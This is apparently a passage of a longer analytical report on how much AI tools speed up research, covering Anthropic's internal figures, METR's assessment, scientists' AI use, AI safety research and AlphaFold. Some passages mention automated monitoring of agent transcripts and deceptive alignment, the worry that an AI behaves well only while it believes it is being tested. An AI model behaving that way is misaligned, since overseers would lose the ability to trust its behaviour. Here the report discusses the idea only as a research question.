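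METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and having each developer work either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the results would reflect their real work less well. Assigning each developer to work always or never with AI would remove the choice between tasks, but make it even harder to recruit the people who rely on AI most.

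Trials of training or new workflows avoid much of this difficulty, because nobody has to give up AI. Studies that randomise access compare AI with no AI, but most groups no longer face that choice. They need to know whether an engineer, a course or a new way of reviewing would help them get more out of the tools they already have. An institute with 20 laboratories and one engineer cannot help all of them at once, so it could draw lots for the order and compare the first ten laboratories with the ten still waiting. It should measure results as late in the process as possible, such as analyses that a colleague has checked and someone has used, because a count of scripts written would favour the stage that AI has already sped up.

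## AI developers as the case of highest uptake

The companies that build AI models already have almost everything that an engineer could bring to those 20 laboratories. Their staff know the tools well, get new models before the public does, and can ask colleagues to fix problems. They also have a strong motive to use the tools, because faster research gives them better models to sell. They are therefore held back more by a task limit than by inertia, and their uplift is a rough guide to the capability ceiling of research done mostly on computers.

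### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last comes from a method the company published in September 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Lines in production code that its records attribute to Claude |
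| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per active contributor |
| Output compared with having no AI | | 4 times as much in March 2026 (median) | Poll of 130 research staff |
| Claude's next research step better than the researcher's | 51% for the best model of November 2025 | 64% for the best model of April 2026 | Another Claude judged 129 moments |
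| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Claude rated a sample of tasks |

The code figures have risen since. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may reflect a difference in what was counted, because Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90% in the spring by including scripts and experimental code.

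Claude's share of the code measures uptake, and it would be just as high if Claude wrote exactly what people used to write, at the same speed. Code per engineer is closer to a measure of benefit, but Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Its engineers at least have little reason to pad their code, since Anthropic does not reward people for the number of lines. The software company in the previous section, by contrast, had ordered its developers to double their pull requests.

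The poll in effect asked staff to estimate their own uplift, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4. In May 2026 METR criticised the company for relying on an earlier staff survey, whose sample size, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence. The forum user wunan quotes an even earlier Anthropic figure, a median of 2 among heavy users, which some readers already thought too high.

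Anthropic tested its models' research judgement using its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. Since Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of winning. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's step had been strong, the judge preferred the model's only about 20% of the time.

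So the result shows that the models are improving on a fixed set of hard cases, not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If every step matters equally and there are no ties, someone who always followed Claude's suggestion would gain only if more than two-thirds of their own steps were detours. Claude is more useful as a second opinion for a researcher who already suspects something is wrong.

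IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One instance of Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated AI's part in it on a scale of no involvement, assisting, collaborating, leading and working alone. Claude worked alone on none of the work and at least collaborated on over 90% of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow the pace of development. But the index relies on Claude to rate Claude's work, and it misses decisions that leave no written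 record.

Outsiders know less about OpenAI and Google than about Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. OpenAI reports that its employees use fifteen times as much of the models' thinking as a typical subscriber, but this measures activity, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for output.

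### What Claude does well and what it leaves to people

The gains are largest where someone has already fixed the goal. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are weak evidence about real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

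In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

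Most research questions have no scoring rule. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, and that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and judging when to give up on an approach. Research judgement is the weak link that Jones expected, and it has appeared in a company where hardly anyone is held back by a lack of tools or training.

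Anthropic's history is also evidence on whether gains come from better models or from better-organised users. Merged code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the next quarter, when staff had Mythos Preview. This looks much more like the jumps Patel expects than the smooth climb Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But Anthropic was also changing its procedures in those months, and merged code belongs to the middle layer of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, which they agree AI has compressed.

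### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa used the uplift formula to work out what eight times as much code implies for research, assuming that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI. The formula needs g, the speedup per hour of coding, but Anthropic reports M, the rise in total code. The two are related by

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is uplift and σ the elasticity of substitution. For each σ, only one g fits. The table shows the results for Kwa's figure of 8, and the same calculation for the 45 in Anthropic's later filing.

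| σ | Code output | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 times | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 8 times | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 0.5 | 45 times | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 45 times | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 45 times | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

If code output has grown 8-fold, the uplift is about 2.8 almost regardless of σ. At a low σ, coding must have become very fast to produce that much code in so few hours, and the freed hours go into other research. At a high σ, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speedup is enough. This agreement is a coincidence, and Kwa shows that it holds only when output has grown about 7- or 8-fold. If output has grown 45-fold, the uplift could be anything from under 4 to over 12, and each row requires something hard to believe, such as coding that is 550 times faster or researchers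 who do almost nothing but code. More probably, many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

That may already have been true of the eightfold rise. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the plausible range is 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is as wordy, correcting for the extra lines reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code, and estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Counting a 1.3-fold speedup in work other than coding would raise an uplift estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's model.

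Research speeds up by less than the uplift, because testing ideas also takes computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays the same, and an uplift of 2 makes it 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Model progress speeds up less than research does, because models also improve when a company uses more computing power to train them. Suppose half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from research. If research goes 1.77 times as fast and training runs grow as before, an eightfold rise in code makes total progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

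By the same reasoning, doubling total progress would require a large uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 4x to 9x, and perhaps 10x by now because the easiest discoveries are made first. Greenblatt guesses about 5x in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had estimated that it would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or 40x if the observed uplift was 4x, which Greenblatt thinks is far too high.

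### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders could not check these figures until METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises.

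METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

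Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the earlier scores being too low.

Estimates of the speedup also depend on the choice of models and dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models that METR included make that reading hard to sustain. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that in Anthropic's own spring estimates the speedup was 1.86 if the faster trend started with one model and 4.28 if it started with the next.

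METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. Progress has accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. For example, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

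Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been the best available evidence on what limits an organisation once uptake is nearly complete. METR did publish its judgement that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

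METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, and kept control of its conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

The access revealed more than Anthropic's public statement in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged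 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing that Anthropic uses to train its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computing used for experiments. If AI lets each researcher prepare K times as many experiments, a sensible company will buy K times as much computing to run them. By Greenblatt's formula, research then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K, and AI supplies only 55% of the gain, measured by the exponents. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computing.

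One weakness of this estimate is that Anthropic has not published how much its experimental computing grew, so Tadepalli infers the growth from the company's incentives. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, notes that Tadepalli also assumes each extra unit of computing costs the same. If computing becomes more expensive as Anthropic diverts more of it from customers, the company would have used less of it for experiments, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. By Tadepalli's numbers, though, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experimental computing before AI's share returned to 80%.

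The dispute is partly about how to divide credit for the gain between AI tools and extra computing. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it useful, so without AI the company would have lost both parts of the gain. Either way, a company hoping to copy Anthropic would get only part of the gain from the tools alone.

Computing could then become the next limit. One researcher METR interviewed was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as Barlark quotes the assessment, and Anthropic lists chip production, electricity supply and the links between chips among the possible limits on progress. METR expects no serious shortage in the coming year, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reads the assessment as finding no obvious bottleneck of any kind. Kwa estimates that computing grows threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula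 would increase research speed by about 60% a year even with no further help from AI.

### Delays that full uptake has not removed

Anthropic has some organisational lag as well. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic responded by having an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. According to IT之家, automatic systems also monitor the agents, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the roughly 50 with the highest priority.

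The other delay, choosing which ideas to pursue, is harder to automate. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. One reader of Kwa's note described a similar experience in product development, where the team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If easier testing does not improve the ideas, a person must still spend time recognising each good one. Neither example shows whether a better way of choosing projects would help or whether choosing is inherently slow.

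### What carries over to an ordinary organisation

Of the features of Anthropic's case, the mix of tasks applies least to other organisations. Kwa assumes that half of the work was coding. A group that spent a fifth of its time on code would have an uplift of about 1.5 at σ = 1, even if it matched Anthropic's eightfold rise. The biology laboratory, with 16 of its 40 hours on code and analysis, would reach about 2.3. That figure assumes that extra analysis can partly replace experiments. If it could not, faster code would give the laboratory an uplift of at most 1.67. And if microscopes matter to the laboratory as much as processors matter to Anthropic, an uplift of 2.3 would make its research only 1.6 times as fast until it bought more microscopes.

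Anthropic's experiments also run on computers, so an agent can start one, watch it and start the next overnight. Many of them produce a number that shows whether the change worked. Cell culture experiments have neither advantage, and a historian or an economist may work on a computer but have no such number to check the result. Anthropic's code is at most a few years old, which probably helps, since the company that He and colleagues studied gained far more in newer codebases than in old ones. Anthropic can also use its models before release, which an ordinary group cannot, so part of that group's lag is a delay of some months that no adviser can shorten.

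The order of the bottlenecks is more likely to carry over. At Anthropic, writing code stopped being the constraint, then review became one, and later so did choosing what to pursue. A smaller group can prepare by setting up automatic checks before its members start producing several times as many analyses. It can also budget for more of whatever its experiments consume, instead of spending everything on AI subscriptions.

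Anthropic's staff have also noticed a drawback. One employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created a slight obligation and some awareness of the other's work. Claude is faster and creates no obligation, but each request to it is a lost chance to work with a colleague. That loss could be larger in a laboratory of twelve, where new members learn the old analyses by asking whoever wrote them, than at a company with written records from thousands of engineers.

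## Research groups outside AI companies: what they use and what holds them back

Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the surveyed scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented. Surveys by academic publishers show lower but fast-growing use. Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* reports that, in a survey by the publisher Wiley, the share of researchers using AI for research and publication tasks rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025.

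### What scientists give to AI

Scientists use AI mostly to work with text and data. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, classified over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. In the Claude chatbot, about a third of the sessions were for data analysis and another third for writing. In Claude Code, nearly half were for data analysis. These figures come from a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Scientists seldom used Claude to generate ideas or collect data, although the 528 researchers in an accompanying survey rated these as the most important parts of their work.

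The task limit explains much of this pattern. Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task in theory. The fifth of tasks with the highest ratings attracted two to four times as much AI use as the average time researchers spend on them would predict, while the lowest fifth, which contains most physical tasks, attracted almost none. But we can't tell from the records how close scientists are to the limit, because a group could use AI heavily for plotting and still make most of its plots by hand.

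In the study's economic model, research output in statistics and computer science would about double if scientists made full use of today's AI, and could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every non-physical step. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions. Even so, a doubling is a more useful benchmark for an ordinary computational group than Anthropic's own eightfold rise in code.

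### How much faster researchers think they are

Researchers believe they have already come close to that doubling. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 other researchers. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's work had become). The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

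The answers differ because some of the work done faster with AI is worth little, such as a dashboard that the project never needed. One of METR's value questions asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them, which makes it harder to count such work as valuable.

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at start-ups reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. They know that developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speedup, so they may have lowered their own estimates. AI may also help less with the work they do.

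METR gives several reasons to discount the results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and half of the participants regularly used Claude Code, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which suggests that people believe what they report but doesn't show that they are right.

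The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, and put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, this is an uplift of about 1.2. It is much more than the one hour a week Danish office workers reported, but well short of METR's figures. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. If the 7 hours don't already allow for this, these scientists save at most 5¼ hours, and their uplift is at most about 1.15.

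### Giving 400 social scientists a coding agent

The best evidence on what a tool does for a research group comes from a randomised trial that began in March 2026, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The trial recruited quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

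| Task | Used AI for it, with free access | Used AI for it, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Checking that results are robust | 39% | 28% |

Free access changed the habits of only about one researcher in ten on any of these tasks, and most of those who had it still did not use AI for them. The trial is therefore much better evidence of the effect of a free subscription than of what a well-used agent could do. Six months is also too short for most new social science projects to become papers, so the extra projects may still produce some or may remain unfinished. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the trial, identifies obtaining data and writing as the bottlenecks. Cleaning data faster doesn't help a researcher who is still waiting for a government office to release it.

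Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. The trial found no such gain in papers over six months, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the kind of researcher who adopts early. Anthropic sells the product it tested, which makes its report of no extra papers more credible.

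### Trust, rules and time

In Wiley's 2024 survey of nearly 5,000 researchers, 63% named a lack of guidance and training as a barrier to using AI, according to eWeek. A course could remove that sort of barrier. But by the following year, many more researchers were using AI and they expected less of it, and experience had evidently taught them some of the tools' limits.

*The Claude Science product guide* reports that 91% of the scientists Anthropic interviewed wanted more AI in their research and 79% named trust and reliability as the main obstacle. The guide advertises a product meant to solve this problem, so the figures suit its purpose, but they are consistent with how much time scientists spend on checking.

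*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that individual scientists mostly have to devise their own checks. Several ran AI-written code on a small sample dataset where they could see what the correct output should be. The study suggests that tools could produce such samples along with the code, and that supervisors could teach students what an experienced scientist looks for in a result. An engineer could set up the sample generation for a whole department, but the teaching takes a senior scientist's time.

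Researchers outside AI companies often have little time to learn new tools. In Elsevier's 2025 global survey of 3,000 researchers, fewer than half said they had enough time for research. Learning a new tool for four hours takes up a third of the week's research time for a lecturer who has 12 hours for research, compared with a tenth for a full-time employee of an AI company.

Rules also vary and are often unclear. Oxford University Press surveyed roughly 2,600 researchers, and nearly three-quarters saw a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use to journals, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of university staff, though the sample was not random. Academics most often raised ethical objections, particularly outside science and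 engineering, while administrative and support staff more often mentioned licences, infrastructure and governance. Training courses alone would not resolve the ethical objections or provide missing licences.

### AI safety research: are tools the bottleneck?

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have publicly debated how much AI can speed up their work. They know the tools well, work mostly on computers, and have an urgent reason to move fast because AI companies are speeding up too.

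One view is that AI will first speed up work with clear feedback. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gave ten research areas scores out of 10 on seven factors, such as task length and the need for new insight. The five areas that make AI more capable averaged 7.5 for quality of feedback, and the five safety areas averaged 3.4. Researchers can time how fast a model trains, for example, but they have no comparable measure of whether it is hiding its intentions. Overall, capability research scored 6.5 and safety research 5.2.

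These scores average one person's judgement, after about a week's work, with ratings from three AI models, and they depend heavily on the weight given to each factor. Alignment theory, the mathematical study of how to make AI pursue the aims people intend, scored lowest at 4.0. Nearly three-quarters of that score comes from one factor, which is that theory needs people more than computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear whether safety teams gain less from AI than other teams do, and propose that companies track this.

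If feedback matters most, groups should start with the parts of their work that follow a fixed procedure. A group that tests models for dangerous abilities writes test questions, runs them on each new model, grades the answers and reports the results. AI can run most of this pipeline now that people have designed it. Automating research itself is much harder, because the AI would also have to decide which ability to test for and notice when the test measures the wrong thing. The post on feedback cites advice from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, to build such pipelines now so that each new model can replace the last.

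Jesse Hoogland and a co-author argue that adopting AI depends on organisations as well as individuals. A group that wants to run many AI agents at once has to divide work among them, check it and decide who is responsible for it, just as factories needed new management and quality control before they could benefit from assembly lines. They see the barrier as largely a matter of organisations being slow to change, and think the people who run safety organisations should remove it.

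*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) predicts a different bottleneck. Africa, an AI safety researcher, expected in March 2026 that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as implementing a published method or running a defined experiment. The scarce skill would then be turning a vague concern into a precise question, followed by judging which directions are worth pursuing.

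Africa's example is deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI might behave well only while it believes people are testing it. Before anyone can test for this, someone has to define it precisely enough that the test measures deception and not, say, ordinary inconsistency. An AI can propose twenty definitions in a minute, but a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. Of the five research agendas Africa considered, three had not found the right precise questions. Africa expects AI to speed up this work about twofold as a sparring partner, and expects no larger change within 18 months. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people whose main skill is implementation.

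Suppose a project needs three weeks to settle on a question and seven weeks to carry out the work. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 weeks instead of ten. Doubling the speed of the work again would save only about two and a half days, while settling on the question twice as fast would save a week and a half. Africa is right that better tools matter little for a group in this position. But a group that still does the seven weeks of work by hand can save over six weeks with help on tools, and the trial with social scientists suggests that many groups outside AI safety are closer to this second case.

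#### Testing the argument

In Anthropic's next-step experiment, Claude seldom improved on a researcher's choice unless the researcher had taken a detour. This result offers Africa only limited support, because the researchers had already chosen a question. The experiment tested how well a model navigates a project, not whether it can find one worth doing.

Mathematics is a test of the other half of the argument, that AI quickly masters well-specified work. In March 2026 the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and Africa guessed that the automation of theory would lag 6 to 12 months behind the automation of experimental AI research. By September a model had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the hardest tier saturated. Von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, set AI companies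 a particle physics calculation that looked too large to complete. Claude completed it about a month later (von Hippel, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026).

So Africa was too cautious about theory, but the error strengthens the main claim. People had stated all of these problems exactly before any AI worked on them, and people or a computer could check the answers. If a precise question now gets an answer within weeks, a researcher who can turn a vague worry into a precise question is more valuable than before.

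*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) gives more direct evidence on asking questions. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to work out the law governing a simulated system with three variables by choosing what to measure. It found the correct law in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions along one variable. The difficulty was in choosing those measurements. A model that prefers simple laws, and makes new measurements only where its candidate laws disagree, may never look at the range where they all fail. The study recommends spreading the first measurements widely and then concentrating on anomalies. A group could write this rule into its agents' instructions, so some failures of research judgement may be easier to fix than Africa assumes, though a system with three variables is far simpler than the question of what deception is.

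Scientists already use AI to help choose research questions. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of the scientists it studied used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI to propose directions, but usually supply the specific question themselves and ask for criticism. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations, and how Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but of little interest until Schwartz brought in specialists, who steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

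Africa admits that the evidence on turning concerns into questions is thin, and the 18 months run until September 2027. It is also unclear whether research taste is a separate ability or would emerge from better general reasoning. An engineer who can't choose a group's questions can still relieve the bottleneck indirectly, by maintaining the group's software so that the person who can choose them has more time. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Interviewees also said that senior engineers get more out of AI tools, because junior ones tend to accept poorly designed code.

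### Experiments keep their own pace

Carrying out the work is still the slow part of laboratory research, because much of it is physical. About 44% of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. For these groups, AI that proposes more hypotheses will mostly add to the backlog.

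How fast a field can check results matters as much as how fast it can produce them. Hall writes that mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, whereas biologists checking a protein's predicted function have to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories might speed up that step, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that so far they can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

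Approvals can be sped up, even though they look just as fixed to the person waiting for them. Drugs normally take 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to approval. During the AIDS epidemic, regulators created faster procedures, and saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, took six years. An ethics committee or regulator could speed up other reviews too, though part of the delay is time spent on safety checks.

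Computing budgets restrict some groups much more than others. The post that scored ten areas of AI research rated pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, as the area most dependent on computing power, and alignment theory as hardly dependent on it. For a university group that works on large models, a coding agent may mostly help to prepare experiments that the group cannot afford to run.

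### How structural biologists took up AlphaFold

In structural biology, AI suddenly became able to do one expensive step almost perfectly. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the program AlphaFold2 and a free database of 365,000 predicted shapes, which it expanded to over 200 million a year later. Nobody had to buy a licence or connect a server, so the usual integration delays hardly applied.

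Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found no fall in the number of experiments after AlphaFold's release. Biologists deposited new experimental structures at the same rate as before, or slightly faster, and the leading journals kept publishing them. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study, in early 2024, came from data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

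AlphaFold sped up one step of the experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them in a specialised facility, and work out the protein's shape from the pattern the X-rays make. The last step is much easier with a similar known structure as a template, which researchers studying unfamiliar proteins usually lacked. AlphaFold's predictions can serve as templates. Among proteins with no known relative, the share that researchers solved with a template rose by 21 percentage points from just under 50%. By the end of the period, over half of the template-based structures of proteins with no close known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those for proteins that had one.

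Growing crystals and getting time at the X-ray facility took as long as before, which may be one reason the total did not rise. After collecting the data, researchers take a median of 11 months to deposit a structure, and another 5 months usually pass before its release, mostly while the paper goes through a journal. Hill and Stein also suggest that some biologists may keep doing experiments because that is what they trained for. But predictions do not fully replace experiments. About 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position, and it typically predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug researcher may need the shape it takes when bound to a particular molecule.

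Uptake of AlphaFold was fast but soon levelled off. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) treats a citation of AlphaFold as a sign that a group used it. Papers citing it produced 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024, and 38.7% of those from cryo-electron microscopy, a newer method. Growth followed the S-shaped curve of earlier technologies so closely that the first 18 months of data were enough to predict where it would flatten. Citations miss people who used the tool without mentioning it. Even so, a free, famous and accurate tool took several years to reach a minority of projects, partly because many did not need it.

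The larger effect was on which proteins people studied. Sun and colleagues found that the share of new structures from unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied. Hill and Stein found that other basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, though some of this rise may be work that moved from the second group to the first. In the first three years, they found no increase in early drug research on the proteins that had lacked a known structure, but their data leave out most of companies' private work.

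Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab which found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more novel structures than non-users. But the two groups differ in other ways, and Sun and colleagues show that users take on harder proteins, so the figure is weak evidence of how much an average group would gain by adopting AlphaFold.

AlphaFold fitted easily into crystallographers' work because they already had software that could use its predictions as templates. Most laboratory uses of a coding agent don't fit into existing work so readily. Where a tool does fit, an outside helper has little to add. In crystallography, the remaining delay comes from growing crystals, getting time at facilities and publishing in journals.

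### Barriers in a research group

Several of the barriers need action from more than one party, and the table puts first whoever has to act first.

| Barrier | How it appears in a research group | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what agents can do | Members have access but still clean data by hand | An outside helper, or a colleague who already uses agents |
| Scattered data and undocumented code | An agent cannot find or run last year's analysis | The head of the group, by giving permission and time; then an engineer |
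| Slow checking | Scientists spend much of the saved time on verifying output | An engineer, with test data and automatic checks; senior scientists, by teaching; better models |
| No licence or approved system | Staff may not use AI on confidential data | The university or institute |
| Too little research time | Nobody has a free week to learn or reorganise | Heads of department and funders |
| Ethical objections | Some members refuse to use AI | Nobody from outside; the members themselves, after discussion |
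| Unclear disclosure rules | Authors hide AI use or avoid it | Journals and funders |
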